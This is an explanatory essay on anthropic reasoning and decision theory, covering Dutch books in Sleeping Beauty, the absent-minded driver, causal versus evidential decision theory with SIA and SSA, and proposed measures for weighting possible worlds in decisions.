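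Christopher Hitchcock had already found a Dutch book against the causal halfer. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each waking he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A causal halfer thinks both bets are fair, and she would be keen to take them if the terms were slightly better. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on Sunday's bet and gains 10 on the waking bet. If it lands tails, she gains 15 on Sunday's bet and loses 10 at each of the two wakings. She loses 5 overall either way. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet, because she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20.

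An evidential thirder faces a sure loss on a different set of bets, which DiGiovanni (2024) paraphrases from Briggs in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. For example, Sunday's bet could win 17 on heads and lose 14 on tails, while the bet at each waking loses 19 on heads and wins 6 on tails. Tails brings two wakings, so the evidential thirder counts a win of 12 and takes the waking bet because 2/3 × 12 is more than 1/3 × 19. With both bets, she loses 2 whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19) or tails (12 − 14).

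In 2010 Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and its variants. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why the two bet alike. Suppose a bet pays X in a world where Beauty wakes N times. An evidential halfer expects to take it N times, so she multiplies the world's ordinary probability by NX. A causal thirder counts only X, but her credence in the world is already proportional to N times its ordinary probability. Both accept the bet if the sum of probability × N × X over all worlds is positive.

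A Dutch book is fair only if the bookmaker uses no information that Beauty lacks. Hitchcock makes this point with a book that seems to work against thirders. On Sunday Beauty buys a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads, and on Monday she buys one that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only because the bookmaker doesn't offer the second bet again on Tuesday. If she knows that he offers it only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in tails falls back to 1/2 and she declines the bet.

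Briggs's proof covers only cases where Beauty has the same information at every waking. Kai Draper and Joel Pust describe a case where her information differs, because the bookmaker tells her that it is Monday before he offers a bet. A halfer who follows Bayes' rule then becomes 2/3 confident of heads, so she will pay 20 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. If she also paid 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on tails, she loses 5 however the coin lands, whichever decision theory she uses. "Double-halfers" avoid this loss because they keep their credence at 1/2 after they hear that it is Monday, but they have to give up Bayes' rule.

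### White rooms and black rooms

Conitzer's own Dutch book uses the same gap and is harder to escape. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without any memory of an earlier waking. A coin with a white side and a black side determines the colour of Monday's room. A second coin, with a grey side and a side marked "opposite", determines the colour of Tuesday's. If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black.

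Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he also offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 on "opposite". He never offers this second bet in a grey room. If she takes everything, she gets:

| Coins | Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Bet before the experiment | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
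| White, grey | White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, opposite | White | Black | −20 | +9 +9 | −2 |
| Black, opposite | Black | White | −20 | +9 +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out the last row of the table. Each of the other three rows has exactly one white waking out of two, so halfers and thirders agree that the rows are equally likely, and both put the probability of "opposite" at 2/3.

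A causal decision theorist values the waking bet at 2/3 × 33, which is 22, and won't pay 24 for it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that the colour of the room doesn't affect how she thinks, so if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. By accepting, she therefore gains 18 in the "opposite" case and loses 24 in the grey case. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or 4, so she accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in black rooms too. Before the experiment, she would have expected this policy to lose 3.

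She goes wrong because she counts her bets in black rooms only in the worlds that are still possible after she has seen white. This biases her sample of black rooms, because the world she has ruled out is the one where accepting in a black room loses money. Conitzer says the evidential halfer usually succeeds because two mistakes cancel out. She counts each act several times in worlds with several similar wakings, and she fails to give those worlds extra probability. Here the white and black wakings are similar enough for her to make the first mistake, but she can tell them apart, so she no longer makes the second mistake that would cancel it.

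An evidential decision theorist could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that the Dutch book needs to work in only one version of the story, so we can stipulate that Beauty has learned from a brain scan that colour doesn't affect her decisions. He also doesn't think amnesia is essential. Two psychological twins, one who wakes only in white rooms and one who wakes only in black rooms, lose money from a joint account in the same way.

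On Sunday, Beauty would plan to refuse the waking bet, and Armstrong's first principle protects her here by requiring her to keep to that plan. But this works only if she still counts the black-and-grey world after seeing a white room. If she drops that world and then treats all her choices as linked, she makes the same calculation as an evidential decision theorist and loses 2.

### The absent-minded driver

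CDT with SIA does best in these tests. The absent-minded driver, introduced by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in 1997, shows most clearly why. A driver is on a road with two intersections that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

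If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by letting chance decide. Suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection. He then reaches the second intersection and exits there with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². His expected payoff is:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he arrives at an intersection and reconsiders. On this plan he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so by SIA he is 3/5 confident that he is at the first. Suppose he keeps this credence and asks which chance of continuing, q, would be best if he used it here and at any later intersection. His expected value is 4q − 3q² at the first intersection, as before, and 4 − 3q at the second. The weighted sum, 3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q), is highest at q =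 1/3. He now wants to switch to a plan whose expected value was only 1 when he set out, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn.

A causal decision theorist with the same credence has no reason to change. He takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given, with a 2/3 chance of continuing, and considers only what to do at this one:

- If he exits, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so he expects 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
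- If he continues from the first intersection, he expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Together these give 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so he is content to choose between them at random, as planned. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no benefit in departing from it.

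The agreement follows from how the plan's value changes with p. If the driver raises p slightly, the value changes by the sum of the effects of continuing at each intersection, each multiplied by how often he gets there. Continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first intersection, which he always reaches, and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The sum is 4 − 6p, the slope of the original curve. SIA gives each intersection a credence in proportion to how often he reaches it, so the causal thirder's comparison is this slope divided by a constant. The slope is zero at the best plan, so he is indifferent between continuing and exiting.

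A causal halfer does slightly worse. He gives the first intersection too much credence and settles on a p of about 0.74, which gives an expected payoff of 1.316 instead of 1.333. An evidential halfer does as well as the causal thirder. Every trip passes at least one intersection, so arriving at one doesn't change the probability he gives each route, and he repeats the calculation he made before leaving.

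The causal thirder needs some way of randomising. If the driver's only options are to always exit or to always continue, neither policy is ratifiable. When he expects always to exit, he must be at the first intersection, and continuing once would get him 4. When he expects always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting is worth 2 on average, while continuing is worth 1.

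### Credences made to order

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that CDT with SIA always allows the best advance policy, as it does for the driver, if the only agents involved are exact copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, asked how widely the method works when other agents only resemble the decision-maker or predict her.

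They start with Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating you, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the closed box, and if you aren't, it costs you a thousand dollars. A causal decision theorist who assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation therefore expects taking one box to bring $499,500 more than taking both.

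The same approach works with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Suppose he tosses a coin. On tails he simulates you and fills the box according to what the simulation does, and on heads he fills it at random. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after heads and two after tails. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. Either probability is enough to make a causal decision theorist take one box.

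Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only her twin Theodora defects, and 2 if both defect. Theodora decides twice, with amnesia in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She is also more indecisive than her sister, so if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

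Dorothea can interpret this odd formula in terms of simulations. Suppose that on each occasion Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 Theodora does what most of them do, and otherwise she does the opposite. This reproduces the formula exactly. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by SIA Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is in a simulation, where cooperating may cause Theodora to cooperate. If she expects to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, she has no causal reason to change. This is also the best policy she could choose in advance, worth about 2.19.

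Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists only if the formula linking the agents is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts that can be written with no negative coefficients. They extend this result in two ways. If the formula is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and the best policies in those models approach the best policy in the real problem. If the formula is differentiable, the agent needs to model only what would happen if she changed her policy slightly. This is enough for causal decision theorists because they consider only small departures from the policy they expect to follow.

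"Generalised generalised thirding" does without the simulations. It defines a dependant as any part of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, and weights each dependant by how strongly it responds when the policy shifts. The agent's credence in being a particular dependant is proportional to that weight multiplied by the number of times she expects the dependant to act. She also uses a rule that converts each of her acts into what the dependant would do. With these credences, a policy is ratifiable for a causal decision theorist exactly when no small shift towards any act would improve its advance value. The best advance policy always meets this condition.

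In another version of the twins' problem, Dorothea has taken medication that makes her choose at random one time in five. She thinks the probability that Theodora cooperates in both of her decisions is the same as the probability that her own medicated choice is to cooperate. Her best policy is to try to cooperate every time. With a weight of 0.8 on herself and 2 on each of Theodora's two decisions, her credence is 1/6 that she is Dorothea and 5/6 that she is Theodora. Cooperating loses her 2 if she is Dorothea and gains her an expected 0.6 if she is Theodora, for a net expected gain of 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

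But Cooper and colleagues also solve this problem with a local simulation model, in which Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 1/3. Credences of 1/6 and 1/3 both support cooperation, and infinitely many other sets of weights are acceptable too. Since Dorothea would act the same way with either credence, it is hard to regard either as what she should really believe about who she is. The numbers look more like a device for getting the right policy out of causal reasoning.

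The method also allows bad policies. In the version with the indecisive Theodora, a Dorothea who expects always to defect is content to do so, for a payoff of about 2.08. If she expects to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, she is equally content with that, although it is the worst policy and yields only about 1.68. This happens because the slope of the payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. An ADT agent avoids this problem because it compares whole policies.

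In some problems, no reasonable credences lead a causal decision theorist to the best advance policy. Such problems can arise when a small change in the agent's policy can make another agent's behaviour change abruptly. "Reasonable" here means that she gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, believes that her act affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to being in situations that can't occur. Cooper and colleagues also assume that an agent who randomises at several points does so independently each time, and they show that the results fail without this assumption.

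A committed causal decision theorist might not want this result. Cooper and colleagues judge a policy by what its adoption would indicate about the world, which is an evidential standard. If a predictor examined your genes at birth, a causal decision theorist making plans at any later date would still plan to take both boxes.

### What are the credences for?

If an agent has to adjust her credences until they produce the best advance policy, she may as well choose the policy directly. Armstrong takes roughly this position, though he offers ADT as a practical way to secure certain gains, without claiming it is the ideal decision theory. He reports that people often reply by asking what we should really expect to see when we look at the stars.

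Armstrong answers in *Anthropics and Fermi* that a probability estimate is itself a decision. Under a proper scoring rule, your honest estimate has the best expected score, so choosing a probability amounts to choosing the number with the best expected score. If there are copies of you, you must again choose whether to average their scores or add them. Averaging treats being copied like a coin toss between two futures, and gives SSA. Adding suits someone who wants as many copies as possible to be as accurate as possible, and gives SIA. Armstrong sees nothing in the idea of accuracy that favours either.

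The scores also depend on a reference class. Suppose we also score outsiders whose estimates don't depend on Beauty's. If she adds the scores, the outsiders contribute an amount she can't change, so her best credence stays the same. If she averages them, her best credence in heads falls as the number of outsiders grows, exactly as it does for an SSA user who has them in her reference class. Armstrong suggests including only estimates linked to one's own.

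A commenter on the post objected that how we decide differs from what we observe. You can resolve to bet as if a penny lands heads 99% of the time, but if you offer people such bets, you will see heads about half the time and lose money. Armstrong replied that an agent who starts out open to other possibilities will learn from the tosses, whether we describe her in terms of probabilities or decisions.

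The commenter then imagined remembering many experiments with copies in which the frequencies matched SIA to the tenth decimal place. He said he would start to value his copies accordingly, and would do the same for SSA if his memories favoured it. So he thinks he has something to learn, while Armstrong thinks the commenter has to decide whether two copies having the same experience matter twice as much as one. The counting problem supports Armstrong's view to some extent, since Beauty would have to choose between counting wakings and counting trials even if she had perfect records.

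Other philosophers think that the question about belief has a separate answer. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends SIA as the better rule. He suggests we consider accepting even its most notorious consequence, that a philosopher could be nearly certain, without any observations, that the universe is one of those with vastly more observers. He grants that SIA can lead people to break plans they would have wanted to make, and he advises anyone worried by this to adopt an updateless decision theory without giving up on epistemology. People with different values and decision theories can all wonder whether they live in an infinite universe, and he doesn't want them to have to settle their ethics first.

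Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, argues for the thirder's answer without appealing to bets. He imagines that Beauty has a lucid dream on each day and derives 1/3 from ordinary updating, indifference between cases she can't tell apart, and the rule that credence should follow known chances. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that nothing in this kind of inference is special to observers. The same structure applies to any set of things when we are uncertain how one of them was selected, and established methods can handle it. He is criticizing Bostrom's method, but if he is right, Armstrong also gave up on probability too quickly.

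DiGiovanni defends the pairing that looks worst, EDT with SIA. Besides the Dutch book, he considers Paul Christiano's objection that this pairing double counts. Suppose you think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time shows "true". You should surely accept odds of up to 99 to 1. Now suppose a hundred copies of you each consult their own calculator. If the statement is true, about 99 of them see "true", and otherwise about one does. An evidential decision theorist who has already updated to 99% also weights each outcome by the number of copies betting with her, so she accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

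DiGiovanni replies that this is no reason to change what one believes. An agent with this credence double counts only if she both uses EDT and cares about her copies' winnings. To avoid this by changing her credences, she would have to fit her view of the world to her ethics and decision theory, and someone unsure about EDT would have to adjust hers by some intermediate amount. He finds this bizarre. He also points out that Conitzer's Dutch book works against evidential decision theorists who don't update on their own existence, so giving up SIA wouldn't guarantee that they avoid Dutch books.

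He thinks Beauty will avoid a sure loss if she can bind herself on Sunday, because she will commit to taking only Sunday's bet. If she can't bind herself, she wakes up believing that tails is likely, and he sees no reason why what might have happened in a world that doesn't exist should make her refuse a bet that looks good given that belief. Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, had also denied that a sure loss proves Beauty irrational, though he was defending halfers.

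This defence is consistent, but it gives Beauty a reason to distrust her later self. Whenever she can commit in advance, she will arrange to act as though she won't update. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argued that an agent may not want to fix a specific policy now, because her future self will be better at working out what to do. On this view, she would do better to make herself updateless altogether, as would most other agents who could. The commenter found it strange that updating on one's existence could be correct if almost nobody would end up doing it. DiGiovanni can answer that a belief may be true even if its holder has arranged never to act on it, but such a person is choosing as Armstrong recommends.

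## How can the decision-relevance of a possible world be defined?

Decision-relevance measures how much a possible world should count in a decision, before we know the particular options. When Beauty considers the coupon, tails counts double because she buys twice if the coin lands tails, but she can work this out only because she knows the offer. Someone planning a career doesn't yet know what choices will come up, but may still want to know which possible worlds to plan for.

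### Cook's decision-worthiness

Tristan Cook proposed an informal measure of this kind in 2022, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He was studying "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they take over. For part of the study he set probabilities aside and asked how far one should behave as if one were in a particular world. He calls this a wager, and the size of the wager is the world's decision-worthiness. It is the product of three factors:

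- his prior credence in the world
- the expected number of copies of him in civilisations that go on to become grabby
- for a total utilitarian, the resources that such a civilisation will control, and for an average utilitarian, those resources as a share of what all grabby civilisations control.

Suppose you assign a prior credence of 90% to a world that contains one copy of you, whose civilisation will control 10 units of space, and where no other civilisation expands. You assign the other 10% to a world that contains 100 copies of you. In that world, each copy's civilisation will control 5 units, and all grabby civilisations together will control 1,000. A total utilitarian would score the first world 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9 and the second 0.1 × 100 × 5 = 50, so she should mostly act as if she were in the second. An average utilitarian would score the first 0.9 × 1 × 10/10 = 0.9 and the second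 0.1 × 100 × 5/1,000 = 0.05, so she should act as if she were in the first.

A world that contains no copies of an agent has zero decision-relevance for her. Cook points out that this happens in two ways. If she uses SSA with only her exact copies in her reference class, she gives such a world zero credence. If she is updateless, she still gives it some credence, but that credence is multiplied by zero copies.

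For the third factor, Cook assumes that a decision matters in proportion to the space that the civilisation eventually controls, and he counts only copies whose civilisations become grabby. He acknowledges that the effects of a decision might fade long before any expansion begins, in which case the extra space would add nothing. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, considers the possibility that most of our copies instead live in short-lived simulations run by advanced civilisations. If so, a good deed with short-term benefits happens many times. Tomasik argues that this greatly raises the relative importance of short-term help even if the scenario is unlikely, though he doesn't claim to have shown that such help matters more than the far future.

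### From marginal utility to a weight on worlds

Cook chose his factors because they seemed to be the ones that matter. A later proposal, which introduced the name "decision-relevance", is an attempt to derive a weight from expected utility.

In this proposal, a possible world is a complete description of everything that ever happens, including what the agent does. An agent therefore can't change a world by acting. Her act makes some worlds more probable and others less, and a good act is one that shifts probability towards better worlds. The marginal utility of an act A is:

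MU(A) = Σ [P(W | A) − P(W)] × U(W)

The sum runs over all possible worlds W. P(W) is the probability of W before the agent has chosen, P(W | A) is its probability given that she does A, and U(W) is the utility of the whole world.

*Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco, 2024) uses the more usual formula, in which evidential expected utility is a sum over states. Each term multiplies the probability of a state given the act by the value of the act in that state. A state, such as "the coin landed tails", leaves open what the agent does, so the value has to depend on both the act and the state. A complete world already includes the act, so U(W) depends only on the world.

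By Bayes' theorem, P(W | A) equals P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A). Substituting this into the first formula gives:

MU(A) = Σ [P(A | W)/P(A) − 1] × P(W) × U(W)

The factor in square brackets depends on the act. It is positive for worlds where the act is more likely than it is overall, and negative for worlds where it is less likely. The rest, P(W) × U(W), depends only on the world. The first definition of decision-relevance is the absolute value of this product, |P(W)U(W)|, because a terrible world can be as important to a decision as a wonderful one.

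The next step is to measure each world against the average. All the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the choice, so the changes in probability add up to zero. We can therefore subtract the same number from every U(W) without affecting MU(A). The proposal subtracts the expected utility over all worlds, EU, and then divides by it:

DR(W) = |P(W) × (U(W)/EU − 1)|

DR(W) is the decision-relevance of W. Leaving out the probability of W gives its decision-relevance potential, |U(W)/EU − 1|, which measures how far the world's value is above or below average, as a fraction of the average. If EU is 50, a world worth 100 has a potential of 1, and a world worth 55 has a potential of 0.1.

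### The part of the world that a decision affects

A human decision directly affects only a minute part of the universe, so the final version of the definition replaces the utility of the whole world with the utility of this part. For a short-term decision the part might be the Earth, and for a long-term one it might be all the space that our descendants will settle. The formula becomes:

DR(W) = |P(W) × NUS × (1 + CorrM)|

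NUS, the normalised utility shift, measures how much better the directly affected part of the world is in W than on average across worlds. CorrM, the correlation multiplier, accounts for other agents whose decisions are correlated with the agent's own. It equals the size of the part of the world where those agents act, relative to the directly affected part, times the strength of the correlation. If 999 exact copies of the agent each affect a region as large as the agent's own, CorrM is 999 and the last factor is 1,000. If the correlation is half as strong, CorrM is 499.5.

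The formula assumes that the agent is impartial and that her utility rises in proportion to the amount of good. Otherwise CorrM needs a further multiplier for how much she values what happens in the correlated regions, which is zero if she cares only about her own region.

In Sleeping Beauty, CorrM is 0 after heads and 1 after tails. If NUS has the same size in both worlds, the heads world has weight 1/2 × 1 and the tails world has weight 1/2 × 2, as in Armstrong's calculation for an agent who adds up her copies' gains.

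This formula is a model of which parts of a world a decision bears on, whereas the earlier ones follow from expected utility by algebra. Its user must choose a stand-in for NUS, such as the number of our descendants or the resources they will control. Different stand-ins and different views about correlation lead to the competing ways of weighting worlds.

The derivation starts from P(W | A), the probability an evidential decision theorist uses. The proposal accommodates CDT by setting CorrM to zero, or by having the agent place no value on what correlated agents do. Either change produces a suitable number but describes a causal decision theorist poorly, since she can accept that her copies will choose as she does and can care about the results.

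It would be more natural to change the probabilities. Joyce (1999) holds that CDT and EDT disagree only about the epistemic perspective from which to judge an act, not about value. Fusco's formulas show the same thing. The causal version replaces the probability of the state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. We can do the same with worlds, using P_A(W) for the probability that W would be actual if the agent did A. The factor that depends on the act is then P_A(W)/P(W) − 1, for any world with a non-zero prior probability. We no longer use Bayes' theorem, but the factor that depends only on the world is still P(W) × U(W).

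### Testing the definition

The tests below come from none of the works named above. They use invented numbers and need only arithmetic.

Adding the same number to every utility shouldn't make any difference, because it changes nobody's preferences, as Abram Demski notes in *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex*. Take three equally likely worlds with utilities of 10, 4 and 1, and subtract first 10 and then 5 from each:

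| Utilities | Expected utility | Ratios of probability × utility, ignoring signs | Ratios of recentred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 1 | 5 | 10 : 4 : 1 | 5 : 1 : 4 |
| 0, −6, −9 | −5 | 0 : 6 : 9 | 5 : 1 : 4 |
| 5, −1, −4 | 0 | 5 : 1 : 4 | undefined |

The first definition fails this test because it makes the best world the most relevant in the first row and gives it no relevance in the second, although both rows describe the same preferences. The recentred scores keep the same ratios, but they become very large as expected utility approaches zero and are undefined at zero, where the formula divides by zero. Leaving out the division fixes both problems and gives |P(W) × (U(W) − EU)|, which has the same ratios and is always defined.

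A more serious difficulty is that a complete world already includes the agent's choice, so there is no decision left to make in it. We can use the measure to guide decisions only by applying it to groups of worlds, such as all those where alien civilisations are common, so we need a score for a group. The obvious method uses the group's total probability and average utility.

But if two groups cover all the possibilities, this method always produces a tie. Suppose one group has a probability of 90% and a utility of 10, and the other has a probability of 10% and a utility of 0. Expected utility is 9. Without the division, the first group scores 0.9 × 1 and the second 0.1 × 9, which are both 0.9. Any other numbers also give a tie, because the differences from the average, weighted by probability, must add up to zero. So the recentred score doesn't help someone decide whether to plan for many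 alien civilisations or for few.

Grouping also hides part of what an act does. The marginal utility of an act has two parts when we divide the worlds into groups, G:

MU(A) = Σ [P(G | A) − P(G)] × U(G) + Σ P(G | A) × [U(G | A) − U(G)]

U(G) is the average utility of the group, and U(G | A) is its average utility given the act. The first sum covers changes in the probabilities of the groups, and has the same structure as the formula that decision-relevance came from. The second sum covers what the act achieves within each group. If nothing you do is evidence about how common aliens are, the first sum is zero and the second is the whole value of your act.

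For example, a town is deciding whether to strengthen its dam. If the winter is mild, the outcome is worth 100 whatever the town does. If it is severe, the outcome is worth 10 with a stronger dam and 0 without one. Mild and severe winters are equally likely, and an observer thinks the town is equally likely to decide either way. There are then four equally likely worlds, with an expected utility of 52.5:

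| World | Utility | Recentred score | Contribution to the value of strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild winter, stronger dam | 100 | 0.23 | +11.9 |
| Mild winter, same dam | 100 | 0.23 | −11.9 |
| Severe winter, stronger dam | 10 | 0.20 | −10.6 |
| Severe winter, same dam | 0 | 0.25 | +13.1 |

The last column multiplies each world's probability by its difference from expected utility, with a plus sign if the town strengthens the dam in that world and a minus sign if it doesn't. The mild-winter contributions cancel out, and the severe-winter ones add up to 2.5. Strengthening the dam is therefore worth 2.5 more than average, entirely because of its effect in a severe winter. Yet the four worlds' scores are close together, and the two winters tie at about 0.45 each, whether we add up the scores of their worlds or use their average utilities.

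The score can also be zero for a group in which a lot depends on the choice. Demski describes a traveller who must take a left or a right path and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to badlands, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. If she is equally likely to take either path, both worlds have an average utility of zero, and so does the whole set of possibilities. Even without the division, both worlds score zero. But she should clearly go left, because she has more to gain or lose in Left World.

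Restricting the measure to the directly affected part helps only in some cases. Suppose the utility of 100 in a mild winter comes entirely from distant places that the dam doesn't protect. Leaving those places out reduces the utility in a mild winter to 0. The average in a severe winter is still 5, so expected utility is 2.5, and the two winters tie again. A mild winter gets a score because it is worse than average, although the town's decision makes no difference there. If the 100 comes instead from the valley below the dam, where the harvest is safe in any mild winter, the restriction changes nothing.

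The restriction therefore removes value that the agent cannot affect, but not value that she could affect but would leave unchanged. The final formula would work better if NUS measured how much her choice could change the affected part, rather than how good that part is compared with the average.

### Measuring what is at stake

A plainer measure does this directly. For a choice between acts A and B, take the probability of each group and multiply it by the difference that the choice makes there:

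Stakes(G) = P(G) × |U(G | A) − U(G | B)|

| Group | Probability | Difference between the options | Recentred score | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild winter | 1/2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Severe winter | 1/2 | 10 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Left World | 1/2 | 2 | undefined | 1 |
| Right World | 1/2 | 1 | undefined | 0.5 |

Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the stakes, and it doesn't matter whether expected utility is zero. The decision also follows directly from the stakes. A stronger dam is worth 5 more than the old one. In expectation, going left gains the traveller 1 from Left World and loses her 0.5 from Right World, so she goes left.

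Whether Beauty buys or refuses a coupon at £x makes a difference to her and her cause of £x after heads and £2(1 − x) after tails. These stakes are equal when x is 2/3, which is the ADT price for an agent who adds up all the purchases.

Applying this measure requires knowing the options, but decision-relevance was supposed to be available before anyone knows them. An agent can still estimate how much difference her choices usually make in each group. One reasonable estimate is the number of agents who will choose as she does, multiplied by the resources that each of them can influence. Cook multiplies these two factors by the prior for a total utilitarian. His informal measure therefore handles the dam example better than the formal one does, provided that "resources" means resources whose use depends on the decision, of which there are none in a mild winter.

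The groups' probabilities also must not depend on the act, and CDT and EDT disagree about which groups qualify. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can divide the worlds by whether the closed box is full, and taking both boxes is better in each group. An evidential decision theorist can't use these groups, because her choice is evidence about the box. She can divide the worlds by whether the predictor is right. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Taking one box is worth $999,000 more if he is right and $1,001,000 less if he is wrong. Weighted by probability, that is a gain of $989,010 and a loss of $10,010, so she takes one box and expects to be $979,000 better off.

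Neither measure settles the dispute between the two theories, and an agent has to choose a theory before she can calculate the stakes. When her own existence depends on her choice, she may not find a suitable way to divide the worlds.

The stakes also depend on how finely the traveller divides the possible worlds. If she groups Left World and Right World together, the average difference between the paths is only 0.5, because the advantage of going left in one partly cancels the advantage of going right in the other. Separately, the two worlds have stakes of 1 and 0.5. A group may therefore look unimportant because an agent doesn't know which option is better there, even though the choice matters a great deal. Grouping the worlds is acceptable if she has to act now, but it would lead her to underestimate the value of finding out more. If a guide could tell her which world she is in, her expected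 result would rise from 0.25 to 0.75.

### Probability as a degree of caring

Each of these measures starts with the probability of a world and multiplies it by something that depends on the agent's values. Wei Dai has questioned whether the probability is itself independent of her values. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* he considers four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean:

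- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Worlds can be real to different degrees, and the weights are those degrees.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are how much I care about each one.

Wei Dai's main worry is that the weights look arbitrary. Before I have observed anything, they should represent complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. A popular suggestion is to give more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and complete ignorance gives me no reason to choose one language over another. Wei Dai leans towards the fourth reading, in which the weights reflect my values, because arbitrariness is least troubling there, since nobody expects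 my values to follow from a state of ignorance.

A commenter objected that this makes wishful thinking rational, because if no fact determines which worlds count, someone could care only about worlds where everything turns out as they want. Wei Dai replied that people don't care in that way. He asked the commenter whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he saw a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. Dai argued that if the commenter would carry on much as before, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point but said he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked, which looks like evidence about the world he lives in rather than about his preferences.

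Part of Wei Dai's case is that expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so behaviour may reveal only the product. If we halve the weight of a severe winter relative to a mild one and double the difference that the dam makes in it, the town has the same reason to strengthen the dam. A commenter on Demski's post gives an example from finance, where traders use "risk-neutral" probabilities that already include the value of money. Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, but a pound is worth twice as much to investors in a recession. They will pay twice as much for a contract that pays £1 in a recession as for one that pays £1 in a boom, as if money were equally valuable in both and a recession had a probability of 2/3.

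Demski's post describes a more surprising exchange, which grew out of work by Richard Jeffrey, Ethan Bolker and Vladimir Nesov. It represents each event as an arrow whose horizontal component is the event's probability and whose vertical component is its probability times its utility. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes both the probabilities and the utilities but preserves every preference, as long as no probability becomes negative. If we rotate the traveller's arrows by 30 degrees, the probability of Left World given that she goes left falls from 1/2 to about 1/4, but going left is still the better option.

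The ratios between worlds' recentred scores stay the same however we divide the agent's preferences into probabilities and utilities. Without the division by EU, a world's recentred score equals the area of the parallelogram formed by that world's arrow and the arrow for all worlds together, and a rotation doesn't change areas. This invariance is an advantage over |P(W)U(W)|, though it doesn't help with the dam.

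None of this proves that probabilities are preferences. Another commenter favors the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from conditions on consistent belief before introducing any preferences. On this approach, probability and utility are distinct even if we can't always separate them by watching what someone does.

Betting odds don't reliably separate a world's probability from its stakes. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi notes that ten dollars is worth little after hyperinflation, so the odds at which you would bet on hyperinflation don't reveal how likely you think it is. Your odds on aliens would have the same problem, because the number of alien civilisations affects how much of the universe humanity can expect to influence, and so how much good a dollar does.

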